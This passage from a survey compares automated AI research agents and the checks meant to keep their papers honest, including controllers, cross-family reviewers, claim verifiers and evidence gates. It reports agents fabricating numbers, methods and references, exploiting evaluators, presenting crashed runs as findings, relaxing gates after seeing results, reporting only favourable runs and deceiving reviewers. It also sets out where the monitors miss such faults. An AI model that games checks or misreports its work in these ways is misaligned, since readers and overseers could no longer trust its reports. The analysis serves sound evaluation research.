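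The inspection did not look for misattributed numbers either. In the hand-labelled sample of *Beyond fabrication*, these made up about four in five unsupported numbers, and a check that only tested whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87–95% of them. AutoResearchClaw's registry should do better, because it compares each number with values from the same experimental condition, but it may miss a number reported under the wrong metric. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a paper in which a system it calls ARC, probably AutoResearchClaw, reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a benchmark with a scale from 0 to 1. The system had computed this number, but as an internal quantity not meant to be the score.

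Another gap appears in one of Liu and colleagues' own cases, where the agent was comparing eight forms of cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform by repeatedly splitting a small dataset. All eight had exactly zero bias and zero variance, which almost certainly meant that the experiment was broken. An automatic check flagged the identical results, but the run continued. The zeros were in the registry, so the paper passed the numerical check even though its results couldn't show how the eight forms compared. The paper scored 4.0.

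### How SAGE diagnoses a failed experiment

A repair loop can fix a crash, but an experiment that runs and gives a useless result needs a diagnosis. Agents usually read the logs, settle on one explanation and act on it. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, built SAGE, which compares several explanations first. It runs on AutoResearchClaw's software and replaces the way that system recovers from failure:

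1. If the experiment produced no measurement at all, SAGE repairs the code.
2. Otherwise, it summarises how the result changed over successive attempts. One measure is 1 minus the last gain divided by the first. If the first revision added 4 points and the last added 0.2, the value is 0.95, which suggests that progress has stalled.
3. A model proposes three to five explanations, each with evidence from the run, and labels each one as a fault in the method or in the experimental design. It has to try again if all the explanations have the same label or if any of them lacks evidence.
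4. A separate critic checks the explanations, corrects the labels and scores the severity of each fault from 0 to 1.
5. A fixed rule selects the repair for the most severe fault. Below 0.4, SAGE accepts the result, and from 0.4 to 0.5 it makes a small local correction. From 0.5 to 0.8 it revises the method or the design, and from 0.8 it abandons the hypothesis or redesigns the whole experiment.

Suppose loss filtering, the invented method for training on badly labelled data, shows no gain. The method may be at fault, because it throws away difficult examples with correct labels. Or the design may be at fault, because the test set is too small to reveal a one-point gain. If the critic scores the first explanation at 0.6 and the second at 0.7, SAGE changes the test and leaves the method alone.

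SAGE also has a rule for disappointing results. If a model judges with a confidence of at least 0.6 that the data are valid, SAGE may refine the method but may not discard the hypothesis. In the logged runs, this rule overrode 11 decisions to start again. It ought to reduce selective reporting, because an agent can't keep changing hypotheses until one succeeds. If SAGE still has no measurement when its repair budget runs out, it writes no paper.

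The critic is a control between agents because the fixed rule acts on its score, so the agent that proposed the explanations can't ignore that score. The control is weaker if both agents run on the same model, as they apparently do.

### Evidence that SAGE's diagnosis helps

SAGE obtained relevant measurements on 11 of 12 topics, against 5 of 12 for AutoResearchClaw's software with the new diagnosis switched off. Ma and colleagues attribute two of the baseline's failures to technical faults unrelated to the method. Without those two topics, SAGE still leads, with 9 of 10 against 5 of 10. Ma and colleagues credit this lead to the whole recovery process, including the code repair in step 1, so the result doesn't show how much comparing explanations contributes.

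Their ablation was supposed to answer this question. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the papers out of 10 from the text alone:

| Version | Lowest and highest score |
| --- | --- |
| Full SAGE | 5–8 |
| No separate critic | 5–7 |
| Only one explanation | 3–7 |
| No diagnosis, only code repair | 0–6 |

Each range depends on two papers, and Ma and colleagues give no averages. The first row conflicts with their topic-by-topic results, in which SAGE scored 4 on one topic and wrote no paper on another. If several explanations help, they seem to do so mainly by preventing the worst papers. The evidence for the critic is a single point at the top of the range.

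SAGE's reporting check covers numbers in tables but not in the prose. If a table entry doesn't match a measurement to within 1%, SAGE replaces it with dashes. In a biology paper, the text gave a bacterial growth rate of 0.4678 per hour, which was a real measurement, but the table cell for it was blank. Another table in the same paper showed a blank in bold as the best value. The judge gave this paper 5 out of 10 and the baseline's paper 6, although the baseline's paper reported no measurements and was openly presented as a plan. Another of SAGE's papers named a dataset that its code had never used. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't detect such errors.

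On one statistics topic, SAGE ran out of repair attempts and wrote no paper, while the baseline wrote one with unsupported claims. One of Ma and colleagues' comparisons scores a missing paper as zero, which penalises SAGE for the more honest outcome.

### Why the evaluations disagree

Liu and colleagues report that AutoResearchClaw beat AI Scientist v2, the tree-search version of The AI Scientist, by 54.7%. Ma and colleagues found that AI Scientist v2 did better, both with an AI judge and in a blind review by three people with PhDs in machine learning. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), who were on neither team, also compared the two systems in *ARAC*. The rows of the table use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a row.

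| Evaluation | Material and judge | AutoResearchClaw | AI Scientist v2 | SAGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liu and colleagues (0 to 1) | Experiments on 25 topics, two AI reviewers | 0.648 with scripted advice, 0.596 without | 0.419 | Not included |
| Ma and colleagues (0 to 100) | Code, results and papers on 12 topics, one AI judge | 24.8 | 48.2 | 52.0 |
| Ma and colleagues (1 to 10) | Six machine-learning topics, three human reviewers | 3.00 | 4.72 | 5.67 |
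| Cui and colleagues (0 to 100) | Separate research stages based on 200 accepted papers, AI scoring and code tests | 67.9 | 61.68 | Not included |

AutoResearchClaw had scripted advice when it led AI Scientist v2 by 54.7%, and AI Scientist v2 had none. In the fairer comparison, where neither system has advice, AutoResearchClaw still leads by about 42%, so the advice doesn't explain the reversal.

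A difference in task explains some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues compared experiments and short write-ups, and never scored full papers by AI Scientist v2. Their average for AutoResearchClaw's unassisted papers, 4.03, is not far from the human reviewers' 3.00. But the systems' ranking also reverses on running code, where the task is more similar. Liu and colleagues gave AutoResearchClaw 0.562 and AI Scientist v2 0.442, while Ma and colleagues' judge gave them 20.8 and 51.7 out of 100.

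The most likely cause is that the two teams tested different versions of AutoResearchClaw. Ma and colleagues use the name for SAGE's baseline, which falls back on a single free-form explanation when a run fails. This baseline only refined experiments, at most twice each, whereas the published system can refine an experiment ten times and also change direction. Liu and colleagues report that their unassisted system failed to produce valid results on 2 of 25 topics, while the baseline had no relevant measurements on 7 of 12. Harder topics may explain part of this gap, since half of Ma and colleagues' topics came from outside machine learning.

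Missing papers then had a large effect on the AI judge's average. The baseline produced six papers, and each missing one counted as zero. An average of 24.8 over twelve topics therefore means about 49.6 for the papers that existed, close to AI Scientist v2's overall 48.2. (The topics it finished were probably the easier ones.)

The human reviewers' score of 3.00 can't be explained this way, because it excludes a topic on which the baseline produced no paper. The reviewers criticised unfinished experiments and tables full of placeholders. Some of those placeholders may come from Ma and colleagues' check, which removed untraceable numbers from both the baseline's and SAGE's tables. AI Scientist v2's papers went to the reviewers unaltered, which may have favoured it.

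The human sample is also very small. Ma and colleagues used a Wilcoxon test, which compares two systems topic by topic. With six topics, the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is 2/2⁶, or 0.031. They report this value for SAGE against AI Scientist v2, so SAGE must have scored higher on all six. They count only five topics for AutoResearchClaw, so the smallest possible value for any comparison with it is 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold. They report no test between AutoResearchClaw and AI Scientist v2. Their records are inconsistent too, because the topic-by-topic results list no AutoResearchClaw paper for two of the six topics, yet the reviewers scored it on five.

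The language model may matter too. Liu and colleagues ran every system on GPT-5.3-codex, while Ma and colleagues used one model throughout but didn't name it. Ríos-García and colleagues' results suggest that a scaffold may work well with one model and not another.

Both teams also had an interest in the outcome. Liu and colleagues built both AutoResearchClaw and the benchmark on which it won. The benchmark gives half its marks for the analysis of results, including an explicit verdict on each hypothesis. AutoResearchClaw's second debate is designed to produce such verdicts. Ma and colleagues have no obvious stake in AI Scientist v2, their baseline, but SAGE's improvement looks larger if that baseline is weak.

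Cui and colleagues' ranking favours AutoResearchClaw, mostly because of its code, which earned 23.95 of 30 points against 18.77 for AI Scientist v2. AI Scientist v2 was better at writing up results, with 19.20 of 25 points against 17.39. Ten PhD candidates also ranked the systems. They put AutoResearchClaw first for research proposals, but AI Scientist v2 first and AutoResearchClaw second for both experiments and writing. The automated scores for experiments had put AutoResearchClaw first and AI Scientist v2 fifth, so changing the judge can reverse the order even when the systems and tasks stay the same. Cui and colleagues supplied the correct results for the writing stage, so their scores don't show whether either system reports its own experiments honestly.

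*AutoResearch* (2026), by the developers of a competing system at EvoMap, comes closer to measuring this. Its audit of the systems' files found 15 confirmed problems for AutoResearchClaw on an image-retrieval task and 7 on a matrix-multiplication task. The original AI Scientist had 27 and 8, and EvoMap's system had the fewest, with 5 and 4. The audit can't settle the ranking because it covered only two tasks and EvoMap has an interest in the result. It also did not include AI Scientist v2.

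Together, these evaluations suggest that AutoResearchClaw writes better experimental code than AI Scientist v2 when its full recovery process is running. They don't show that its papers are better or more truthful. The most direct evidence on truthfulness from either team is the three papers with invented values that scored well after Liu and colleagues switched off the numerical check.

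## YouRA, ARIS and Mechanist: checks by a separate agent

In YouRA, by Woo and colleagues, a separate language model called the controller decides whether a study continues, goes back or stops. It works from a written record of the study and never reads the research agent's full conversation. By contrast, the roles that debate in AutoResearchClaw can criticise a study but can't stop it.

### YouRA's record and controller

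YouRA turns a topic into a main hypothesis and splits that hypothesis into three to seven smaller ones. One text file holds the state of the whole study. For each smaller hypothesis, it contains the gate result, the main findings, and pointers to the plan and the evidence. It also lists the failed hypotheses and records the time and author of every change.

A "must work" gate blocks a hypothesis until the experiment meets a set criterion. With a "should work" gate, the system records the limitation and continues if the experiment fails and there are no improvements left to try.

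The research agent runs on a Claude model, and the controller is OpenAI's GPT-5.2. At each step, the controller reads a short summary of the file and a pointer to the latest output. It can then let the run end, tell the research agent to resume, or stop the run and call for a person. Because the controller doesn't read the agent's reasoning, the agent has little chance to persuade it to accept a bad result. But the agents doing the work also write to the file, and if one of them records an undeserved pass, the controller may be unable to detect it. A separate detector, which looks for mock data and typed-in results after each experiment, has to catch the problem first.

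Once the agent has drafted the paper, three AI reviewers read it. One compares the claims and numbers with the recorded results, one reads the abstract as an impatient conference reviewer would, and one questions the novelty and the fairness of the baselines. The agent revises the paper until no major objection remains. The reviewers work in isolated contexts but run on the same Claude model as the writer, and the controller only decides whether to run another round. The impatient reviewer could make overclaiming worse, since claiming more is an easy way to make an abstract more exciting.

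### One failed experiment, with and without the controller

Woo and colleagues published the record of one failure. The agent tested a method that relies on a fixed threshold and measured accuracy on the group of examples where the method did worst. The method reached 71.3%, compared with 78.6% for the baseline.

When an experiment fails, YouRA first tries to repair the code, in case of a bug. If the gate still fails, a reflection step looks for the cause. In this run, it found that the threshold broke down on small, unbalanced groups, and that the predicted pattern disappeared when more than 5% of the labels were wrong. It classified the failure as a problem with the hypothesis, so the study had to return to the hypothesis debate, with an instruction to replace the fixed threshold with one that adapts to the data. The controller reads the record of the failure and sends the research agent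 to the right stage. In later debates, YouRA must consult the record before proposing anything new.

Woo and colleagues don't show the same run without the controller, but the design of their ablation indicates that the research agent would have decided in its own session whether to move on, using a simple check of its output. The run had produced a result file containing the 71.3% figure, so a check of that kind could have let the study through to the writing stage. The session that built the method would then have written it up, and nothing outside that session would have enforced the failed gate.

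When the controller was missing, the AI judges that scored the papers described agents reporting the output of crashed runs as completed findings, relaxing gates after seeing the results, and letting studies shrink far below their plans without trying again. When the record was missing, the judges described numbers that disagreed between sections and tables, code that ran a different experiment from the one in the paper, and agents that reported only the favourable runs. These descriptions fit what each part is supposed to do, but they come only from the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Woo and colleagues don't count how often each fault occurred.

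### What the two ablations measured

Woo and colleagues removed the record and the controller one at a time. Without the record, each stage received a short summary of the study inside the conversation. They ran every version on ten machine-learning tasks with three Claude models. Four AI judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the papers from 1 to 10. The judges also received the code, results and logs, but Woo and colleagues cut off the end of this material when it was too long for a judge.

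| Research model | Version | Clarity | Soundness | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Full system | 7.50 | 3.98 | 4.20 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | No record | 7.17 | 2.73 | 2.88 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | No controller | 7.22 | 2.25 | 2.38 |
| Opus 4.5 | Full system | 7.73 | 4.58 | 4.45 |
| Opus 4.5 | No record | 7.47 | 3.10 | 3.33 |
| Opus 4.5 | No controller | 7.28 | 2.92 | 3.25 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Full system | 7.72 | 4.92 | 5.05 |
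| Sonnet 4.6 | No record | 7.55 | 4.20 | 4.10 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | No controller | 7.53 | 4.83 | 4.70 |

Averaged over the three models, the overall score fell by 1.13 points without the record and by 1.12 without the controller. Both falls were statistically significant (*p* = 0.004 and 0.003 after correction for multiple tests). Soundness fell by about 1.15 points in each case, but clarity fell by only 0.25 without the record and 0.31 without the controller.

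Clarity held up because the same model still wrote the paper, and a crashed run doesn't affect its grammar or structure. The soundness score covers whether the data support the claims, whether the code matches the paper and whether the results are real. A judge can only assess these things by comparing the paper with its artifacts, and the problems caused by the missing parts show up in that comparison. Honest reporting can also make a paper harder to read, because it adds failed runs and qualifications. When Woo and colleagues switched off the reflection step with Sonnet 4.5, clarity rose by 0.08 points while soundness fell by 0.83.

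With Sonnet 4.6, removing the controller lowered soundness by only 0.09 points. Woo and colleagues suggest that a stronger model partly makes up for a missing component, and here it made up for nearly all of the loss in soundness. A controller may matter less as the research model gets better at deciding when to stop, though ten tasks are too few to be sure.

The controller ablation also changed several things at once. It removed the separate context and the only OpenAI model in the system, and it altered the debate about hypotheses, which the controller had helped to run. The controller also gave the research agent more attempts by sending work back. The fall of 1.12 points therefore can't be attributed to the loss of independence alone. Testing a Claude controller in its own context would show how much of the fall came from losing the OpenAI model.

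Woo and colleagues also counted false content in 30 papers from each of three complete systems. Four AI judges flagged invented results, invented methods, bad citations and mathematical errors, and three people checked 270 of these flags and confirmed 75%. Corrected for false alarms, the counts were 317 for YouRA, 429 for the benchmark's own agent and 298 for AI Scientist v2. The difference between YouRA and AI Scientist v2 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.57), even though AI Scientist v2 has no comparable record or controller. Woo and colleagues did not repeat the count for the ablated versions, so the soundness score is still the best evidence that these two parts make papers more truthful. YouRA used real data in 27 of its 30 papers, compared with 17 for AI Scientist v2 and 11 for the benchmark's agent, but it also had different tools for finding data.

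Because YouRA can try new hypotheses after earlier ones fail, one may eventually pass by luck. In the 30 benchmark runs, the system sent a study back 86 times after repairs had failed, 5 times to redesign the hypothesis and 81 times to the choice of research question. One run went back 11 times, making twelve attempts. If each new hypothesis had a 5% chance of passing its gate by luck, the probability of at least one lucky pass in twelve attempts would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The file keeps the failed attempts, but Woo and colleagues describe no rule that requires the paper to mention them, so readers may not learn how many hypotheses came before the one that passed.

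### ARIS and reviewers from other model families

YouRA's controller and research agent come from different developers, but Woo and colleagues put little emphasis on this. It is the main idea of *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026). Yang, Li and Li assume that any long task performed by a single agent is unreliable, so they pair an executor, which does the research, with a reviewer from another model family. By default, a Claude model does the research and a GPT model reviews it, or the other way round. ARIS recommends using two model families but doesn't enforce it.

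The executor may give the reviewer only file paths and the aim of the review, not a summary of its work, because the reviewer would then assess the summary and could inherit its mistakes. The reviewer opens the files, gives a score and lists what needs fixing, and the executor revises. The loop ends when the score passes 6 out of 10 with no critical objection left, or after four rounds even if critical objections remain.

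Yang and colleagues warn that an executor trying to raise its score will find ways to deceive the reviewer, so they added audits. One reviewer inspects the evaluation code and results for faults such as scores that depend on the model's own predictions. The system then labels each claim as supported, partially supported or invalidated. Finally, a new reviewer with no memory of the project compares the manuscript with the result files, looking for wrong numbers, hand-picked seeds and overly broad claims. In the loss-filtering study, this reviewer could find that the paper reports five seeds while the files contain three.

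However, a failed audit of the experiments doesn't stop the work; it only prevents the system from labelling the affected claims as fully supported. Yang and colleagues call the whole procedure an advisory safety net, so it is weaker than a verification gate. One of the editing steps also removes "unnecessary hedging", and could delete a qualification that the evidence requires.

Yang and colleagues argue for mixing model families because two copies of one model share blind spots, while a model with different training should make different mistakes. They also borrow an argument from game theory, but say that it is only an analogy. Their only evidence is the overnight run in which a draft's score rose. That run included no comparison with a reviewer from the same family, and they explicitly decline to generalise from it.

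### Do different models make different mistakes?

Some evidence from outside research writing supports the blind-spot argument. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models check answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had produced each answer. Every checker was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself. The effect remained after adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how readily the other checkers accepted each model's errors.

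A different model can still make many of the same mistakes. Suppose that the writer and the reviewer each misjudge a share *p* of all claims, and that their errors have a correlation of ρ. The chance that the reviewer is wrong about a claim that the writer got wrong is then

*p* + ρ(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 30%, the reviewer would miss 30% of the writer's mistakes if their errors were independent (ρ = 0) and all of them if their errors were perfectly correlated (ρ = 1).

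Measured correlations lie between these extremes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which would raise the 30% to 57%. Together, the nine judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower average of 0.21 among ten judges, which would raise the 30% to 45%. These judges did not review research papers, so the percentages only illustrate how much less a second check can catch when its errors are correlated with the first.

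A more accurate reviewer may share more errors with the model that wrote the paper. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or use the same base architecture, which is a reason to choose a reviewer from a different model family. But it also reports that accurate models share more errors with each other. Hossain and colleagues likewise found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different providers.

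Using a weaker model as the reviewer doesn't solve the problem either. In the mathematics tests of *Hard2Verify* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 could not identify errors in the work of two stronger models from other developers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini did worst when checking its own answers, which fits the blind-spot argument. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so those errors may have been harder to find.

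Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a change of model family more directly, using small open models and 300 factual claims. Two roles quoted evidence, and an auditor judged each quotation without being told whether it was meant to support or refute the claim. Using an auditor from another family did not make the final verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single judge's verdicts. This is the clearest evidence against the argument, though larger models reviewing whole studies might behave differently.

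*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) gives a more favourable result. A strong reviewer from another family found 58% of factual errors and 53% of inconsistencies, while a fresh session of the original model found 48% and 37%. On code, the reviewer from the other family found slightly more of the errors (40% against 37%) but raised more false alarms, and only 36% of its objections were correct, compared with 47% for the fresh session. False alarms matter more when a reviewer can block a paper, because each one delays good work or pushes the writer to weaken a sound claim.

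A separate reviewer can help even if it is the same model as the writer. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that the model has a narrower task when it checks finished work. It can recompute one number, look up one source, or compare several attempts that disagree. Part of the benefit that Yang and colleagues expect from a second model family may therefore come from a fresh context and access to the files, both of which ARIS also provides.

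Yang and colleagues have outlined an experiment that could separate these effects but have not run it. A model would criticise at least 12 paper drafts alone, alongside a second copy of itself, or alongside a different model, with the same computing budget in each case. Three raters who didn't know which setup was used would assess the results, including the share of real problems found and the rate of false alarms.

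### Mechanist and the reproduction of 16 papers

Mechanist combines isolated contexts, a verification agent and a reviewer from another model family, but the order of the checks limits the outside review. In Wang and colleagues' design, the workflow ends as soon as the verification agent finds the results reliable and robust, and GPT-5.4 reviews the work only if verification fails. The experiment and verification agents used the same Claude model in the case studies, so both could miss the same error and the study could end without the outside review, when a different model would be most useful.

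The verification agent checks experiments and conclusions, but this doesn't guarantee a consistent paper. In one case study, a "teacher" model with unsafe habits generated apparently safe training text, and a "student" model trained on that text became less safe. The teacher is Qwen3.5-9B in the main text but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix. This matters because the standard form of the experiment starts both models from the same base. People may well have introduced the discrepancy, but a check that ends with the experiments would miss it either way.

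To test how reliably Mechanist runs experiments, Wang and colleagues took claims from 16 recent papers on the inner workings of AI models. Mechanist, Claude Code and The AI Scientist each received the claim without the paper or its code, and had to design and run their own experiments. Three human experts and two AI judges, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, scored the 48 attempts with the same rubric. The rubric covered data use, design, execution and analysis, including whether the reported results came from real runs.

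The human experts scored Mechanist from 83.3% for design to 92.2% for execution, about 9–13% higher than Claude Code and 31–38% higher than The AI Scientist. Both AI judges also put Mechanist first, but by smaller margins. It led in all nine research topics in the experts' scoring but in only five in the AI scoring. With 16 papers spread over nine topics, the results for any single topic are weak evidence.

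Wang and colleagues think the experts were better at spotting subtle errors in method. That is plausible, but they don't say whether the experts knew which system had produced each attempt. They also say that Claude Code used Opus 4.8 but don't name the language models the other two systems used in this test, so differences between the models could explain part of the gap.

None of this lead can be credited to verification, because Wang and colleagues never tested Mechanist without the verification agent alone. They ablated only the knowledge graph, and they explain the lead by other factors. The AI Scientist often used up its budget on missing software and unusual file layouts. Claude Code handled those problems better but sometimes chose a less suitable method. In one experiment, Mechanist used the technique the task called for, while Claude Code substituted another. Mechanist also tuned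 the strength of its interventions on separate data, while Claude Code used a fixed value. Mechanist's library of methods could account for both differences.

All 16 claims also came from published papers, and the rubric gave a system credit for agreeing with the original paper or plausibly explaining any disagreement. A system that tends to confirm any claim it is given could score well on that criterion. To test whether the verification agent prevents overclaiming, Wang and colleagues would have to include claims known to be false and run the evaluation with and without that agent.

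## ScientistOne and EviBound: no claim without recorded evidence

ScientistOne and EviBound treat a claim as unsupported until the writer links it to a recorded source, such as a line in a log. In YouRA, ARIS and Mechanist, by contrast, the reviewers have to find an unsupported claim before they can object to it. The *ScientistOne* paper, by a team at Google Cloud, came out in May 2026.

### What ScientistOne records for each claim

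The Google team calls its rule Chain-of-Evidence. It asks for a different source depending on the kind of claim:

- A number must lead back to a recorded output, such as a line in the experiment log.
- A description of a method must lead to the code that implements it.
- A citation must refer to a work that exists and that fits what the paper attributes to it.
- A conclusion must follow from other claims that have their own support.

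The system collects these sources before it writes anything. One agent searches the database Semantic Scholar, reads up to 100 papers in full and stores what it finds. The references in the final paper come from this store. Other agents then try many solutions to the research task. An evaluator program that comes with the task scores each solution, and the scores go into a read-only record.

The writing agent starts with an outline in which every factual claim carries a tag naming its source. A program checks that each source exists and that the headline score matches the best run. A language model looks for overclaims, contradictions and unfair baselines, and the system rewrites the outline to fix them. If too few claims have support after two rounds, the run stops. Otherwise the system writes the paper, and a claim verifier checks the finished sentences, because rewording a claim can mean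 its source no longer supports it.

The verifier compares each number with the tagged log line, asks a language model whether a cited work's abstract supports the sentence, and checks a method by looking for overlap between the sentence and the tagged part of the log. The system drops any claim with a missing or malformed tag. If the source exists but doesn't support the sentence, the system rewrites the sentence or removes it. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) describes a milder rule, under which the system restates such claims more cautiously instead of removing them. The paper becomes final only when no blocking fault remains, so the writer can't ignore the verifier the way the agents in Fei and colleagues' study ignored their own reviews.

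A strict rule will also delete some true claims. In *Beyond fabrication*, most claims that an automatic checker couldn't certify were traceable.

### One number from the log to the abstract

Suppose ScientistOne had run the invented study of loss filtering. Lines 209 to 211 of the log contain the three gains of 0.2, 1.6 and 2.7 points, and line 212 contains their average, 1.5. The outline includes the sentence "Loss filtering raised accuracy by 1.5 points", with a tag for line 212. ScientistOne copies the 1.5 from the outline into the results table and repeats it in the abstract with the same tag. The verifier then extracts the number from the abstract and compares it with the log. Finally, the system removes the tags, so a reader needs the separate records to trace the number to the log.

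The comparison is fairly loose. The verifier accepts a difference of up to 5%, so a paper could report a logged accuracy of 90% as 94%. It also searches three lines on either side of the tagged one. An abstract that gave the gain as 2.7 points, the best seed's result, might pass because that result is on the line above the average.

In the team's main test, 627 of the 639 numerical claims in ScientistOne's 15 papers passed, and at most four of the 12 failures were real errors. This is good evidence that the papers' numbers come from the logs, but weaker evidence that each sentence uses the right number.

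The team also traced a reported score to the wrong run. AI Scientist v2 had worked on Prism, a task about distributing language models across processors. The program it submitted scored 22.79, but its paper reported 25.39, which came from an ablation that ran different code. The writing model had received summaries of every stage of the search and picked the most favourable result. ScientistOne's first check would have caught this, because 25.39 doesn't match the selected run's score.

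The Google team may share some of the blame for this case because it added its own rule for choosing the final program. According to one appendix, the rule selects the highest-scoring program from all four stages, so it should have selected the ablation's program. Another appendix says the rule considers only the first two stages.

### The audit of 75 papers

For the audit in *ScientistOne*, the team ran five systems three times on each of five optimisation tasks from computer systems research. Every system used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit then made four checks on each paper:

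- It ran the submitted code again and compared the result with the paper's score. This check left out one task whose score depends on the speed of the hardware, so it covers 12 papers per system.
- Five AI judges looked for code that broke the rules of the task, for example by exploiting the evaluator. A paper failed if at least three of them objected.
- A program looked up every reference in scholarly databases, and a language model examined near-misses.
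- AI judges compared the method section with the code, again by majority vote.

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers breaking task rules | Hallucinated references | Methods matching the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 (1.5%) | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 (20.9%) | 5 of 15 |
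| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 (9.5%) | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The results for references are the easiest to interpret. DeepScientist had instructions and tools for looking up references, but it did not use them in any of its 15 runs and wrote its bibliographies from memory. ScientistOne and AI Scientist v2 take their references from a database, and neither invented any. AutoResearchClaw's three cases are all the same real paper, cited under a wrong title that came from a list its developers had compiled by hand.

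A paper can report a nearly correct score but describe a method that its code doesn't use. One AutoResearchClaw paper presented a system called STAR for scheduling database transactions, with a compact binary encoding and a quick way to estimate costs. The code had neither, and it ran the full simulator at every step. The reported score of 3,311 was still within about 3% of the 3,214 that the team measured. The team blames AutoResearchClaw's design, in which the writing agent never sees the program's logic. A registry of numbers, like AutoResearchClaw's, can't detect an invented method.

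ScientistOne also produced one paper with a made-up method. The paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code followed fixed routing rules and never called a language model.

A score on the wrong scale can also look convincing. The AutoResearchClaw paper that reported 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 listed a baseline of 1,537,927.99, so the result looked like an ordinary gain of 0.005%. One DeepScientist paper stated that higher was better when the score was a cost to be minimised, which made the worst result look like the best.

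A score that the audit couldn't reproduce may still be correct. For example, five of AutoResearchClaw's programs needed helper files that were missing from the rerun, because the system plans projects with several files and the benchmark accepts only one. The team also advises against comparing AI Scientist v2 with the others on task rules and methods, since most of its failures there came from a poor fit between its design and the benchmark.

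People reviewed every failure that the first three checks flagged, so few of the reported failures should be false alarms. But nobody measured how many faults the audit missed, which matters most for the system with almost no reported failures.

### Who has used the audit

The same team designed ScientistOne and the audit. ScientistOne retrieves its references from a database, matches its headline score to the best run and filters out solutions that break the rules, and the audit tests the same three areas. The results show that these features work, but probably overstate ScientistOne's advantage over systems built for other purposes. The team also adapted the competing systems to the benchmark, changing 19 source files in AI-Researcher alone. The team did not test ScientistOne without the claim verifier, so the results don't show how much of its lead comes from the verifier.

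I found no group outside Google that has used the audit. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, applied it to about 50 papers from a newer system, but four of these researchers had also worked on ScientistOne. They also built three of the audit's four checks into the new system. Without the built-in checks, 39 of 50 papers described their code correctly and 19 of 1,840 references were invented. With them, all 49 papers passed every check in the audit. The additions clearly removed faults that the audit can detect, but because the system had revised its papers against the same checks, the perfect result is little evidence about other kinds of fault.

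*Beyond the Text* (2026) presents another procedure for comparing papers with their code and results. An outsider could apply either this procedure or the Google audit to the 21 papers and programs on the *ScientistOne* project website.

### EviBound's gates before and after execution

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) applies the same principle to whole tasks instead of sentences. Every task gets a contract that lists what must exist if the task has succeeded, including a run identifier, the output files, a "finished" status and, where relevant, a permitted range for each measurement.

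The approval gate examines the contract before any code runs. It rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD", and three agents must all approve the contract with a confidence of at least 0.7. After execution, the verification gate queries MLflow, a program that records experiments. It checks that the run exists and finished, that every promised file is there and that any specified measurements fall within their ranges. If something is missing, the agents get up to two attempts to fix it. Only tasks that pass can enter the report as successes.

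Chen tested three versions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight small tasks, such as training an image model or saving a results file. Each version tried each task once.

| Version | Tasks with verified evidence | The other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts only | 0 of 8 | The agent claimed success on all eight |
| Verification gate only | 5 or 6 of 8 (Chen's tables disagree) | The gate rejected two |
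| Both gates | 7 of 8 | The approval gate blocked one |

The first row probably makes the agent look worse than it was. Its prompts included instructions to criticise its own work, but recording runs in MLflow was optional, and a task without a record counted as a false claim. The agent may have completed some tasks without recording them.

Chen reports a "hallucination rate" of 100% with prompts only, 25% with the verification gate and 0% with both gates. The 25% consists of the two tasks that the verification gate rejected. Chen defines a hallucination as a task that the system marks as verified although the evidence is missing, and by that definition the rate was zero with the verification gate alone. The approval gate seems to have prevented wasted runs and helped the agent complete more tasks, but this experiment doesn't show that it stopped any false claims.

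Chen argues that a single attempt per task is enough, because a run identifier either exists or doesn't. The lookup gives the same answer every time, but the agent may behave differently on another attempt. A system that let false claims through on 31% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of letting none through in eight tasks (0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05).

The main problem, which a larger sample wouldn't solve, is that the final evaluation repeats essentially the same MLflow checks as the gate. A task that passed the gate is almost certain to pass again. Finding out whether the gate lets bad work through would require examining the work in another way. It is also unclear what the tasks were, because the paper describes one of them as loading a dataset in one section, training a model on handwritten digits in another, and recovering from an import error in the appendix.

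The gate may even miss Chen's opening example, a report that claims 94.3% accuracy when the metrics file contains 76.2%. In the published algorithm, the gate checks whether the recorded value lies within the contract's range, but doesn't compare it with the number in the report. If the contract allows anything from 0 to 100%, the false 94.3% passes. ScientistOne's verifier does compare the two numbers.

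The eight tasks took 26 minutes with both gates and 24 without them. The gates are a quick way to stop an agent from reporting a run that crashed or never happened, but neither checks whether the run was a good experiment.

### Traceable numbers and justified conclusions

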